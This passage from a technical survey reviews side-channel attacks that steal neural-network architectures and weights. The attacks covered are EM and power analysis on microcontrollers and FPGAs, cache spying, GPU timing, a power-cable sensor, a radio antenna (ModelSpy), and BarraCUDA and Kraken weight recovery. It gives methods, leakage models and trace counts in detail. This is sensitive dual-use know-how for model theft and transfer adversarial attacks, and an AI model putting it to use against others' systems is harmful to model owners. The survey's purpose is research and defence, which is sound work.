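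The boundary between two layers is harder to see because both sides consist of multiplications and activations. The team found it by applying correlation power analysis (CPA) to EM measurements. A neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies its weights by the network's inputs, while one in the second multiplies them by the outputs of neurons that the attacker has already recovered. The attacker runs CPA under both assumptions about the neuron's layer, and the one that gives the higher correlation is right.

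### Recovering a weight

Batina and colleagues also used CPA to recover the weights. They multiplied the input by each guessed weight and predicted the leakage from the Hamming weight of the product. The table shows invented measurements for four inputs, with the predictions from two guesses.

| | | | | | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | |
| Measured leakage | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.1 | |
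| Product if the weight is 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 15 | |
| Its Hamming weight | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.997 |
| Product if the weight is 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | |
| Its Hamming weight | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.17 |

The measurements clearly fit 3 better than 5. But a guess of 6 would fit exactly as well as 3, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end, which leaves its Hamming weight unchanged.

The weights in the first experiments were fractions, which the chip stores as 32-bit floating-point numbers. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent and 23 give the mantissa, the digits after the leading 1:

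$$(-1)^{\text{sign}} \times 2^{\text{exponent}-127} \times 1.\text{mantissa}$$

In floating-point format, 3 is 1.5 × 2¹ and 6 is 1.5 × 2², so they have the same mantissa and different exponents. Batina and colleagues therefore attacked the mantissa first, then recovered the sign and exponent from the bytes that contain them.

A 32-bit weight has more than four billion possible values, compared with 256 for a key byte. The team limited the search to values between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01, which leaves about 1,000 guesses, or about 500 if the attacker ignores the sign at first. They used 1,000 traces for each attack. They also tried guessing only the first seven bits of the mantissa, which takes 128 guesses.

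One seven-bit attack's best guess for a weight of 0.89 was 0.890625. The attack succeeded despite the mismatch, because 0.890625 is the closest value that seven bits of mantissa can express. A network usually tolerates an error this small, less than a tenth of a percent, although a single wrong bit makes a cipher key useless.

### Recovering whole networks

The attacker works forwards from the first layer and can reuse the same traces for later layers. The work grows in proportion to the number of weights. Batina and colleagues report the following results for larger networks on the ARM chip.

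| Network | Original accuracy | Accuracy after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Side-channel analysis, hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| Handwritten digits, four hidden layers of 200 neurons | 98.16% | 98.15% |
| Small colour photographs, three convolutional layers | 78.47% | 78.11% |

The first of these networks was built to attack ciphers. One run took 9.8 milliseconds, too long to record in enough detail all at once, so the team measured two neighbouring layers at a time. In the network for handwritten digits, the recovered weights were off by about 0.0025 on average.

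The network for colour photographs used a software library from ARM that stores weights as 8-bit numbers. The right guess had a correlation of only about 0.1, and the team needed about 50,000 traces to tell it from wrong ones. About 1,600 should have been enough by the 16/ρ² rule, which applies to unrelated guesses. These guesses were probably closely related, because nearly equal weights give nearly equal products. When the team attacked a later step, in which the software shortens the product to eight bits, the correlation rose to about 0.34 and 10,000 traces were enough.

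These accuracies suggest that the team recovered complete networks, and the digit network alone has about 279,000 weights. However, Horváth, Batina and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most earlier work had concentrated on the first layer. They cited *CSI NN* when describing the idea that success there would extend to a whole network, but questioned that idea because errors in early layers affect later ones. The evidence in *CSI NN* is therefore stronger for recovering individual weights than for recovering large networks.

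### Finding an architecture through the cache

Two of the 2018 teams needed no probe to attack networks on ordinary processors. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) exploited the way processors multiply matrices, which is most of the work in a neural network. To use the cache well, software libraries divide each matrix into blocks of a publicly known size and process them one at a time. A spy program that watches the library's code with Flush+Reload or Prime+Probe can count the blocks and so estimate the size of the matrix.

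An attacker can work out the layers from the sizes of the matrices. In a convolutional layer, one matrix has a row for every combination of an input channel and a position in the kernel. If the previous layer produced 64 channels and this matrix has 576 rows, the kernel has 576/64 = 9 positions, so it measures 3 by 3. Some networks contain shortcuts, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. This addition lengthens the pause between multiplications, which the spy program can detect.

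The team tested the attack on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two standard image-recognition networks. VGG-16 has five distinct kinds of convolutional layer, and the team allowed 32 possible numbers of kernels and 11 kernel sizes for each. That gives 352 combinations per kind and 352^5, or about 5.4 × 10^12, possible architectures. The final version of *Cache Telepathy* reports that the attack reduced these to 16. For ResNet-50, Yan and colleagues report a reduction from more than 6 × 10^46 possibilities to 512. The starting numbers depend on what the researchers chose to count, and the 2018 version gave more than 10^35 for VGG-16. The final numbers matter more because an attacker can feasibly train 16 candidates and compare them.

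Hong and colleagues used Flush+Reload in a simpler way. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, calls a different function for each type of operation, such as a convolution or ReLU. Their attack, DeepRecon, monitors these functions and records the order of the calls. After observing a single run, it averaged one to three errors among the 62 operations of the network VGG19, and two or three among the 173 of ResNet-50.

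The order of the calls also helps to recognize known designs. The team trained classifiers on 650 observations of 13 standard networks. The best classifier identified every network correctly, but average accuracy over repeated tests was 90%.

Unlike Cache Telepathy, DeepRecon doesn't reveal how large each layer is, but it can work even when the multiplications run on another chip. It cannot recover weights or inputs, because it observes only which instructions run, and Hong and colleagues found that the multiplication code executes the same instructions whatever the numbers are.

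### FPGAs and Google's Edge TPU

An accelerator performs many multiplications at once, so each is harder to isolate than on a microcontroller, which performs them one at a time. Several teams nevertheless recovered weights from accelerators on FPGAs. Horváth and colleagues review this work.

Binary networks are the easiest targets because each weight has only two possible values. Dubey and colleagues recovered them with 99.99% accuracy in 2020, and Yli-Mäyry and colleagues reached 100% in 2021. Yoshida and colleagues recovered 8-bit weights. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the product to a running total, so the attacker has to recover the weights in order, using the first to predict the total after the second multiplication and continuing from there. The Hamming distance between the old and new totals can be a better leakage model than the Hamming weight. Gongye and colleagues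 used these methods on an accelerator whose design was encrypted, and recovered the network's layers and 8-bit weights.

An attacker who shares an FPGA with another customer can build a sensor from the FPGA's own circuits instead of using an oscilloscope. The sensor measures how far a signal travels through a chain of gates in a fixed time. When the victim's circuit draws more power, the supply voltage dips and the signal slows down. Early attacks of this kind recovered small grey pictures. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, produced colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, but some of the colour and detail came from a neural network rather than from the victim. The victim's circuit contained only the first convolutional layer. Amazon still gives each of its cloud FPGAs to one customer at a time, so an attacker could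 not yet use the method there.

In *TPUXtract* (2025), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues used EM measurements to attack Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator for small devices. They recovered the type and settings of each layer with 99.91% accuracy, but not the weights. Earlier attacks often compared the victim's trace with those of known networks, so they could fail on a new design. *TPUXtract* instead recovers the network one layer at a time. For each layer, the attacker measures candidates on his own device and keeps the one that best matches the victim.

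### What each attacker already knew

These results are hard to compare because the attackers started with different information. Horváth and colleagues classified the physical attacks by what the attacker knew in advance. The table combines some of their entries with the assumptions behind the two cache attacks.

| Attack | What it recovers | What the attacker already knows or has |
|---|---|---|
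| Wei and colleagues | Input images | Image size and architecture |
| Batina and colleagues | Architecture and weights | Inputs |
| Dubey and colleagues | Binary weights | Inputs and architecture |
| Yoshida and colleagues | 8-bit weights | Inputs, architecture and the accelerator's circuit design |
| Gongye and colleagues | Architecture and 8-bit weights | Inputs, which he must choose carefully |
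| Yan and colleagues | A short list of architectures | A program on the victim's processor and the library's code |
| Hong and colleagues | Types and order of layers | A program on the victim's machine and the same machine-learning software |

For the physical attacks, the review also assumes that the attacker can get close to the device, has an identical one to practise on, and faces no countermeasures. Attacks on modern bank cards, by contrast, have to overcome countermeasures. In 2019, Batina and colleagues knew of no public neural-network software with any protection against side-channel attacks.

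All the physical attacks on network architectures in the review relied on the assumption that convolution kernels are square, which is usually true. Horváth and colleagues found that a 1-by-4 kernel and a 2-by-2 kernel gave very similar EM traces on a Xilinx FPGA, so an attacker who considered only square kernels could easily mistake the first for the second. But the two differed slightly in timing, and an attacker who had recorded both beforehand could tell them apart.

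The team also found that an attacker can learn something about the input without knowing the architecture or the weights. They recorded EM traces while the same type of FPGA classified handwritten digits, and trained a neural network on 90% of the traces. That network identified the correct digit for 88.6% of the remaining traces. The attack reveals only the picture's category, but for a medical scan that may be the sensitive part.

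## What GPUs reveal about a model's architecture, 2015–2026

Large neural networks usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs) rather than on microcontrollers or FPGAs. Manufacturers first built GPUs to draw pictures, which requires repeating one calculation for millions of pixels. Multiplying the large matrices in a neural network is just as repetitive, so the same hardware suits both tasks.

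### Thousands of threads at once

When a program gives the GPU a routine to run, such as a matrix multiplication, the GPU runs it as thousands of threads, each working on a small part of the data. Threads run in groups of 32, called warps, and all the threads in a warp carry out the same instruction at the same time on different numbers. The GPU spreads the warps over its streaming multiprocessors, which each have their own arithmetic circuits and a little fast memory. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Nvidia's Tesla K40, which has 15 streaming multiprocessors and a shared cache of 1.5 megabytes.

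A GPU performs thousands of multiplications at once and a probe picks up their sum, so individual numbers are hard to see. A spy program that watches the cache has a similar problem, because it can't tell which of the many threads displaced its data. Naghibijouybari and colleagues therefore considered Prime+Probe attacks on GPUs "virtually impossible", but *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, lists later versions that worked. If some threads in a warp need one branch of a program and the rest need the other, the whole warp goes through both, which hides the branch each thread needed.

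The layers of a network are much easier to see. An activation function can't start until the GPU has finished the multiplication before it, so the GPU idles briefly between the two and its power consumption drops. Between these drops, thousands of threads do the same kind of work, and each step leaves a long, regular pattern.

### AES keys first

The first side-channel attacks on GPUs still targeted cryptographic keys. In 2015 Luo and colleagues measured the power consumption of an Nvidia Tesla card as it ran AES. They used correlation power analysis (CPA) to recover the last round's key, from which the original key can be calculated.

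A year later Jiang, Fei and Kaeli recovered an AES key from timing alone. Each thread encrypted its own message and looked up results in a table in memory. When several of the 32 threads in a warp need entries from the same block of memory, the GPU fetches the block only once, so the time for a lookup depends on how many different blocks the warp needs. If the table fills 16 blocks, for example, 32 random lookups touch about 14 of them on average, and usually between 12 and 16.

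An attacker who has the encrypted messages can use CPA with timings instead of power measurements. The attacker guesses one byte of the last round's key, works out which table entries the threads would have used, and counts the blocks. If the guess is right, the counts correlate with the measured times.

Naghibijouybari and colleagues point out that the timing attacker has to start the encryption himself and that the power attacker needs physical access to the GPU. Neither method lets one program spy on another running on the same GPU.

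### One program spies on another

Naghibijouybari and colleagues wrote a program to spy on other programs through the performance counters in Nvidia's GPUs. These counters record events such as cache misses so that programmers can find out why their software is slow. A program could see only its own counts, but these changed when another program competed for the same cache and memory. The spy program deliberately used many different parts of the GPU and read its own counters repeatedly.

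The victim was a benchmark program that trains a small neural network. The team varied the size of its input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons and made ten recordings for each size. A classifier that compared each recording with the three most similar ones identified the size with an average precision of 88.6%. The experiment recovered only the size of the input layer, although the paper describes this as recovering the network's internal structure. The same counters worked better on web browsers, where the team used them to identify, with a precision of 93%, which of 200 websites the victim was visiting.

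Nvidia responded by letting administrators restrict the counters to privileged users. *Leaky DNN*, an attack from 2020, got around this restriction. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the attackers installed an older graphics driver that lacked the restriction in a virtual machine that shared a GPU with the victim's. They then worked out settings of three networks that the victim was training, the largest being VGG16. The signal came from context switches, when the GPU pauses one program's work to run another's. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, these switches can reveal the types and order of the layers.

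### Timing the victim's turn

Kim and colleagues presented an attack at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 that needed no performance counters. Programs that share an Nvidia GPU normally take turns, each having the chip to itself for a short time slice. Nvidia had not fully disclosed how long a slice can last, so the team measured it by timing an empty loop on a single GPU thread, first alone and then beside a program that multiplied matrices. Loops of up to 2 milliseconds took the same time in both cases. Slightly longer loops took about 2 milliseconds more beside the other program, because the GPU interrupted them to give that program a turn.

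A program that finishes its work early gives up the rest of its slice, so the length of its turn depends on what it is computing. To measure that length, the spy runs a loop of 2.5 milliseconds. The GPU completes about 2.1 milliseconds of the loop, gives the victim a turn, and then completes the remaining 0.4. The spy measures the total, which also includes about 0.2 milliseconds of overhead:

$$\text{victim's turn} = \text{total time} - 2.5 - 0.2$$

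If the total is 3.2 milliseconds, the victim's turn lasted 0.5 milliseconds. The spy repeats the loop to record one turn after another. It uses only ordinary functions of CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and doesn't have to compete with the victim for a particular cache or memory.

The team ran the spy on three generations of consumer card, the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090, while a victim trained one of 20 standard image-recognition networks from the VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet families. They had already trained an LSTM, a neural network that recognises patterns in sequences, to tell the 20 apart. Its average F1 score, which combines how often its answers are right with how many cases of each network it finds, was 94.4%. Guessing at random would give about 5%. The score was almost the same when the victim trained on pictures the attacker had never used.

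The attack is less reliable when other programs are running on the GPU. With one to three background programs, the average score was 85.9% if the attacker had trained the LSTM with the same number running, and 67.7% if the number was different. In the worst case it fell to 50.2%. An attacker could check how busy the GPU is with a standard Nvidia tool and choose a matching LSTM, but the team did not test this.

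The attack picks a network from a list, so it can't describe one that isn't on the list. Similar networks may also be harder to tell apart. In a thesis on a related method, written at the Polytechnic University of Milan, Motta (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.96 for models with distinct architectures but 0.63 for similar ones.

### A three-dollar sensor on the power cable

All these spy programs must run on the victim's GPU. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) instead held a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of the GPU's power cable. The magnetic field around the cable rises and falls with the GPU's work. The sensor took 47,000 readings a second, far fewer than the oscilloscopes used in attacks on smartcards, but a layer runs on a GPU for long enough that the sensor can take many readings of it.

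The signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but the values in the data had no visible effect on it. It therefore contained information about the architecture, but the team could not use it to find the weights.

Their decoder, an LSTM that reads a sequence in both directions, labels every reading with the step that produced it, such as a convolution or a ReLU. The surrounding readings help because the steps in a network tend to follow common patterns. For example, pooling, which shrinks a picture by combining neighbouring values, often comes after convolutions. *DeepSniffer*, a GPU attack from 2020, had already used such patterns to correct errors, but its signals came from memory traffic.

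Next, separate networks estimate each layer's settings, such as the size of its kernel. They use the strength and duration of the layer's signal and of the step that follows. These estimates can contradict each other, because the output of one layer has to fit the input of the next. For a convolutional layer, the width of the output is

$$s_{\text{out}} = \left\lfloor \frac{s_{\text{in}} + 2p - d(k-1) - 1}{a} + 1 \right\rfloor$$

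Here *k* is the width of the kernel, *p* is the number of blank pixels the software adds at each edge, and *a* is the number of pixels the kernel moves at each step. The spacing *d* between the pixels the kernel covers is usually 1. The brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose the input is 32 pixels wide, *a* and *d* are 1, and the decoder estimates a kernel of 3, one blank pixel and an output of 31. The formula gives an output of 32, so at least one estimate is wrong. Maia and colleagues use a standard optimisation program to find the whole numbers that satisfy all such rules while changing the estimates as little as possible. Here it would change the output to 32. One rule is that kernels have odd widths, which is usually true, but the program would get the widths wrong for a network with even-width kernels.

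The team trained the decoder on 500 networks and tested it on 64 others, some with more than 100 layers. On an Nvidia Titan V, it labelled 96.8% of the readings correctly. Three-quarters of the readings came from convolutions, which last long and are easy to recognise, so this figure overstates the attack's performance. The F1 score was only 0.59 for the sigmoid function and 0.65 for tanh. These functions may finish within a few readings on a GPU, whereas on a microcontroller they take long enough for an attacker to study their timing.

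A stricter test counts the steps an attacker would have to add, remove or change to correct the recovered list. The list needed no corrections for 40 of the 64 networks. Across all 64, the average was 0.118 corrections per step of the real network, or about 12 for a network of 100 steps. The decoder also estimated the settings of convolutional layers with 96% to 97% accuracy.

Maia and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the input size and has the same GPU model and software as the victim. The attacker can train the decoder on a different card of that model. A decoder trained on one GTX 1080 correctly labelled 94.5% of the readings from another in a different computer. The victim also has to process many pictures at once, typically 64 to 96, to keep enough of the GPU busy for a clear signal. Someone also has to place a sensor on the power cable, which is usually inside the computer's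 case.

### An antenna in the next room

*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes ModelSpy, an attack that removes that last requirement. According to Nanowerk (2026), the paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the NDSS security conference. The magnetic field around a cable fades within a short distance, but a GPU also emits radio waves that travel for metres. Its memory clock and voltage regulators radiate all the time, and the strength of these waves changes as the network reads and writes memory. IBM's researchers had found the same effect in smartcards in 2002.

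The team used a radio receiver and an antenna that fit in a 20-litre backpack. All five of their GPUs had memory clocks above 6 GHz, beyond the receiver's range. But the signal spreads over such a wide band that they could pick it up at 5 GHz, just below the band that Wi-Fi uses. After filtering out noise, they kept 10,000 readings per second. An average recording lasted 0.12 seconds.

There are too many possible networks for an attacker to compare such a recording with one from each. If each of 100 layers can be one of five types, there are 5^100, or about 10^70, combinations, even before counting different layer sizes. ModelSpy therefore also labels the recording moment by moment, but it uses a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to take the whole recording into account. Eleven smaller networks then estimate each layer's settings.

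The decoder needs many labelled examples, and labelling radio recordings by hand is slow. Xiao and colleagues noticed that the GPU's memory traffic rises and falls almost in step with the radio signal. Nvidia's profiling software can record and label this traffic automatically on the attacker's computer. They trained the decoder on the memory traffic of 2,300 networks, then on radio recordings of 260 others. It labelled 92.5% of moments correctly when trained on radio recordings alone, and 97.6% when trained on both.

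The team tested the decoder on 260 new networks and five consumer cards, the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. From one metre away, it reached 97.6% accuracy on layer types and estimated 94.0% of the settings correctly. As in the work by Maia and colleagues, the layer-type figure mostly reflects performance on long layers. The recovered lists needed an average of 0.14 corrections per step, and 0.20 for ResNet-101, a deep network with many shortcuts between layers. When Xiao and colleagues applied Maia's decoder to the same radio recordings, its lists needed 0.49 corrections per step.

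At five metres, ModelSpy still labelled 86.7% of moments correctly and got 81.7% of the settings right. At seven metres it labelled only 42.3% correctly, and the team puts its working range at six metres. A concrete wall made little difference, lowering the accuracy for settings from 88.4% to 85.7% on the card used for these tests. A Wi-Fi router one metre from the victim's computer reduced accuracy more than the wall did.

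ModelSpy doesn't need access to the computer or knowledge of the input, but its accuracy depends on how closely its training conditions match the victim's. A decoder trained on one generation of GPU labelled an average of 70.5% of moments correctly when the victim used another. A decoder trained on networks in PyTorch labelled only 66.9% correctly when the victim used TensorFlow, because the two carry out the same layer in different ways. A well-prepared attacker could overcome this by training on both, which raised the figure to 95.0%. The decoder also struggles with unusual designs missing from its training data. The test networks processed at least 64 pictures at a time, and a camera that analyses one at a time would give the decoder much less information.

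### What a stolen architecture is good for

A recovered architecture contains no weights, so an attacker has to train the network before using it, which requires suitable data. When Xiao and colleagues trained their reconstructions of four well-known networks on the same pictures as the originals, the accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. This is weaker evidence of a correct reconstruction than it seems, because different architectures can perform equally well. In a similar test by Maia and colleagues, the reconstructed versions of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, scored about 85%, while the original scored 82%.

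The architecture is more useful for fooling the original. An adversarial example is an input with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer, such as a stop sign with stickers that a car misreads. To calculate the right changes, an attacker needs a network's weights. If he doesn't have the victim's, he can practise on a substitute, like the malware author in the previous section. Xiao and colleagues used a simple method:

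$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

*L* measures the substitute's error on the picture *x*. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error. The attacker changes every pixel by a small amount ε, here 0.03, in the direction that increases the error.

The table shows how often the altered pictures fooled five victim models that classify small colour photographs. The attacker altered the pictures using either several standard networks combined, a ResNet-34, a network with the architecture that ModelSpy had recovered, or one with the victim's exact architecture.

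| Substitute | AlexNet | VGG | ResNet-34 | ResNet-101 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of standard networks | 17% | 31% | 42% | 41% | 24% |
| ResNet-34 | 11% | 36% | 68% | 56% | 13% |
| Recovered architecture | 44% | 49% | 64% | 56% | 59% |
| Exact architecture | 47% | 49% | 68% | 58% | 59% |

The recovered architecture raised the average success rate from 31% to 54%, almost as high as with the exact architecture. But much of the benefit seems to come from knowing the victim network's family. Against ResNet-101, the much smaller ResNet-34 worked as well as the recovered architecture. An attack that only picks a network from a list, as Kim's does, might therefore help an adversary nearly as much as a full reconstruction if the victim uses a standard design.

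Xiao and colleagues expect a closer substitute to also help with other attacks, though they did not test this. One such attack is membership inference, which checks whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training data. Another is copying a model's behaviour by collecting its answers.

The architecture is also the starting point for recovering the weights. Researchers had begun to attack the weights on GPUs by 2023. *Kraken* (2026) studies leakage near the chip and at a distance.

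How much a company loses when only its model's architecture leaks depends on how original that architecture is. Yan and colleagues argue that a good architecture often has high commercial value, but that applies to companies that design their own. If a company trains a published network such as ResNet-50 on private data, most of its secrets are in the weights and the data.

### Data centres and large language models

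Maia, Kim and Xiao all demonstrated their attacks on desktop graphics cards. A data centre is harder to attack because an eavesdropper has to get within a few metres of the right machine, and many similar GPUs may be radiating around it. ModelSpy's tests involved one victim GPU at a time. The attack is more plausible against a computer in an office or a roadside cabinet. A preliminary version with a dish antenna worked from more than ten metres away.

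Software attacks fit the cloud better, since customers may share hardware there, but Kim and colleagues tested theirs only on their own machines. Nvidia's server GPUs since the Ampere generation of 2020 can also be divided into physically separate parts, so that a spy program in one part can't observe the turns of a program in another. When the team reported the attack, Nvidia replied that such leaks are difficult to eliminate without a large loss of speed, and advised customers with sensitive work to use this separation. It protects them only if the cloud provider turns it on and gives each part to only one customer.

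Large language models have a more regular architecture than most of the networks in these experiments. They consist mainly of one block, with an attention layer and a few matrix multiplications, repeated dozens of times. An attacker therefore needs to find only a few numbers, chiefly the block's size and how many times it repeats. ModelSpy did well on variants of BERT, a 2018 language model with this kind of structure, and needed 0.093 corrections per step. *Energon* (2025) also targets transformers, using the GPU's power consumption and temperature.

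The largest language models, unlike BERT, don't fit on a single card. Companies often spread them over several GPUs, each running some of the layers, so an eavesdropper would receive several overlapping signals. Xiao and colleagues suggest separating the signals with several antennas but leave this to future work. They also published recordings of a GPU running Llama, Meta's family of language models. Repeated blocks are visible in the recordings, but they did not report reconstructing the architecture. Meta publishes that architecture, so an attacker would gain nothing by reconstructing it. The models whose architectures are secret mostly run on large groups of server GPUs, where nobody has yet demonstrated these attacks.

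## Recovering weights from a GPU's radiation, 2023–2026

Before 2023, researchers had recovered weights from microcontrollers and FPGAs, but not from GPUs, which run faster and perform far more operations at once. *BarraCUDA* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) described the first attack to recover weights from a GPU.

Their first target was the Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots, drones and cameras. Its GPU has a single streaming multiprocessor and ran at 921 MHz in the experiments, while the microcontrollers Batina's team attacked ran at 20 and 84 MHz. The attacker has the board and can hold a probe against it. He also knows the network's architecture and sees its inputs, but for this board he doesn't need to choose them.

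### The running total as the target

On a microcontroller, an attacker can predict the product of a weight and an input. The Jetson Nano's GPU multiplies and adds in a single instruction and stores only the new running total. Horváth and colleagues therefore predicted the total, which they call a partial sum:

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + w_i \cdot x_i$$

Here *zᵢ* is the total so far, *xᵢ* is the next input and *wᵢ* is the weight the attacker wants. The total starts at zero, and the attacker recovers the weights in order, as in the attacks on FPGAs.

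The neuron in the first section had inputs of 2, 1 and 3 and weights of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2. After the first multiplication, its total is 1.0. An attacker who correctly guesses −0.3 for the second weight expects the total to change to 0.7, which flips six bits of a 16-bit floating-point number. If he wrongly guesses 0.3, he expects a change to 1.3, which flips five.

The attacker tries every 16-bit value between −5 and 5, which makes 35,330 candidates, and keeps the one whose predictions correlate best with the measured radiation. The attack worked with both of the usual leakage models, the Hamming weight of the new total and the Hamming distance between the old and new totals.

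### Finding the right place and moment

To use these predictions, the attacker has to know where to hold the probe and when the GPU updates the total. The network ran on TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained networks. Nvidia doesn't publish the source code, but one of its tools turns the finished program into a list of GPU instructions. The team learned from that list that the GPU runs a convolutional layer in three stages. It clears its registers, does the multiplications and additions, and finally adds the bias and applies ReLU.

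They located these stages in the traces with the *t*-test from leakage assessment (TVLA). This requires a board of the same type on which the attacker can load any weights. He sets all but one weight to zero, records some traces with the remaining weight fixed and others with it set to random values, and looks for moments when *t* exceeds the usual threshold of 4.5.

For one weight, 45,000 traces produced *t* values only slightly above 4.5. The bias leaked far more clearly, with *t* values of about 40 in the slides for a conference talk on *BarraCUDA* (Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024).

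Some of the moments this test finds are useless for a correlation attack. When the GPU loads the weight from memory, for example, the radiation depends on the weight but not on the input, so the attacker has no changing prediction to compare with it. The team therefore also checked which readings correlated with the partial sums.

The same tests helped them place the probe. The leakage was about equally strong above the chip and between two capacitors beside it, but the traces were cleaner between the capacitors, so they put the probe there. Their oscilloscope took 10 billion readings a second, or about 11 per clock cycle. The traces were still hard to line up. The second layer followed the same pattern in only about 40% of them, so the team discarded the rest when attacking that layer.

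### What millions of traces recovered

The network in the preprint had two layers, each with one kernel of five weights and a bias, so the team had only 12 numbers to find. They collected and processed 15 million traces over ten days.

The first weight was −1.22. After 3.2 million traces, the leading candidate was −1.212 and the correct value ranked 106th. It took more than 5 million traces for the correct value to rank first. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers in this range are about 0.001 apart, so they give almost the same predicted totals. The team's slides show correlations of around 0.01. By the 16/ρ² rule, separating the right guess from unrelated ones should then take about 160,000 traces, so most of the traces went into distinguishing the weight from values close to it.

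The team later extended the attack to layers from EfficientNet-B0, a standard image-recognition network, and to a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) presented *BarraCUDA* at the USENIX Security conference in August. The trace counts depend heavily on the board and the number format.

| Target | Weights | Recovered | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny network, Jetson Nano | 16-bit | Two layers, 12 parameters | Over 5 million for the first weight, over 10 million for each bias |
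| EfficientNet-B0, Jetson Nano | 16-bit | Two layers, 9,564 parameters | 20 million at most |
| EfficientNet-B0, Jetson Orin Nano | 8-bit | One layer, 316 parameters | 300,000 on average, 3 million at most |

A later simulation suggests that BarraCUDA did not recover all of EfficientNet's weights exactly. Qaiss and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on BarraCUDA, simulated its attack and adjusted the noise until the simulation matched the real results, as the BarraCUDA team had privately described them. At that noise level, the simulated attack found 86% of the first layer's weights exactly and 76% of the second layer's.

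They also report two conditions that made the original task easier. The network had random weights instead of trained ones. When attacking each weight, the team also calculated the running total from the true values of the earlier weights, whereas a thief would have to use his own guesses, and a mistake in one could spoil those that followed.

Analysing the traces took about five minutes per weight on an RTX 3080 graphics card. A network with 5 million weights would take about 48 years on one card. The work is easy to split across cards because different kernels don't depend on each other, and in the 2024 slides the team put the full cost at $50,000 to $60,000. They thought a well-funded company or state could afford full extraction, though they could not. The estimate assumes that deep layers need no more traces than shallow ones.

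### Eight-bit weights in groups of four

In the 2024 slides, Horváth and colleagues expected the trend towards shorter weights to help attackers. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, and recovering each weight on the Orin Nano did take far fewer traces.

But the GPU's instruction for 8-bit numbers multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds all four products to the total at once. To predict the new total, an attacker has to guess all four weights together, which gives 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. The team avoided this in the first layer by using pictures with a single colour channel, which left three of the four positions empty.

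They used a similar trick on a fully connected layer with 784 inputs and 512 neurons, setting three of every four inputs to zero so that each total contained only one unknown weight. All the neurons receive the same inputs, so one set of traces is enough for the whole layer.

An attacker can't set the inputs of a deeper layer directly, because they are the outputs of the previous layer. Horváth and colleagues suggested two ways around this. The attacker can record many more traces and keep those in which the unwanted inputs happen to be zero, which ReLU makes fairly common, or solve equations to construct images that produce zeros in the right places. The researchers did not show that either method works, and for 8-bit weights they stopped after the first layer.

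### All the threads that share a weight

Most large networks now run on Tensor Cores, units in newer GPUs that multiply small matrices with one instruction. BarraCUDA had attacked the general-purpose circuits, and *Kraken* then attacked Tensor Cores. Four of BarraCUDA's five authors wrote *Kraken* with Ilia Shumailov for the 2026 SaTML conference on machine-learning security.

The main advance over BarraCUDA was a better leakage model. BarraCUDA predicted the total in one thread and treated the rest of the GPU's activity as noise. But the 32 threads of a warp work together, and many of them use the same weights at the same moment. On the Orin Nano, one Tensor Core instruction multiplies a 16-by-16 matrix of inputs by a 16-by-8 matrix of weights. Each row of the input matrix holds a different patch of the picture, and each column of the weight matrix holds weights from a different kernel.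 The warp stores 128 results, 16 for each kernel, and those 16 combine the same weights with different patches.

*Kraken* adds up the predicted bit changes for all 16:

$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{16} HD(s_i, s_i')$$

Here *sᵢ* is the old value in a register, *sᵢ'* is the new value, and HD is the Hamming distance between them. If the 16 patches are unrelated, the sum should correlate with the radiation √16 = 4 times as strongly as any single term. The attacker then needs a sixteenth as many traces, by the 16/ρ² rule.

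The team also placed the probe more deliberately. The Orin Nano's chip has no metal cover over its silicon, and silicon is transparent to infrared light, so they could photograph the circuits through the back of the chip. They used the picture to locate the streaming multiprocessors and held the probe near the registers that receive the results. Every active multiprocessor leaked weights, although some did not leak all of them. Because a warp's timing may vary slightly between traces, they averaged the readings over three to five clock cycles.

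The test network had two layers of 32 kernels, with 8-bit weights in 3-by-3 grids. The team recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. Each result depended on four weights, so they again chose the inputs, setting three to zero and varying the fourth at random so that they could guess one weight at a time. They expected an attack on all four weights together to need more traces, but did not try it.

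The paper gives two averages for the number of traces, in consecutive sentences. In the first, the warp model improves on BarraCUDA, "requiring only 300 k traces on average". In the second, the average "in our attack" is 100,000, compared with millions for BarraCUDA. As written, both figures describe the new attack, so they can't both be right.

Most likely, 100,000 is the new attack's average and 300,000 is BarraCUDA's, since 300,000 is exactly BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights on the same type of board. The "millions" would then refer to 16-bit weights on the older Jetson Nano. If so, the new attack needed a third as many traces as BarraCUDA, not a tenth or less. That is still a good result, because Tensor Cores do more work at once and the team ran the GPU at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz.

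### Several moments in one trace

A convolutional layer reuses its weights across the whole image, so one trace contains many moments that depend on the same weight. *Kraken* combines these moments in what it calls a higher-order attack, a term taken from attacks on masked smartcards.

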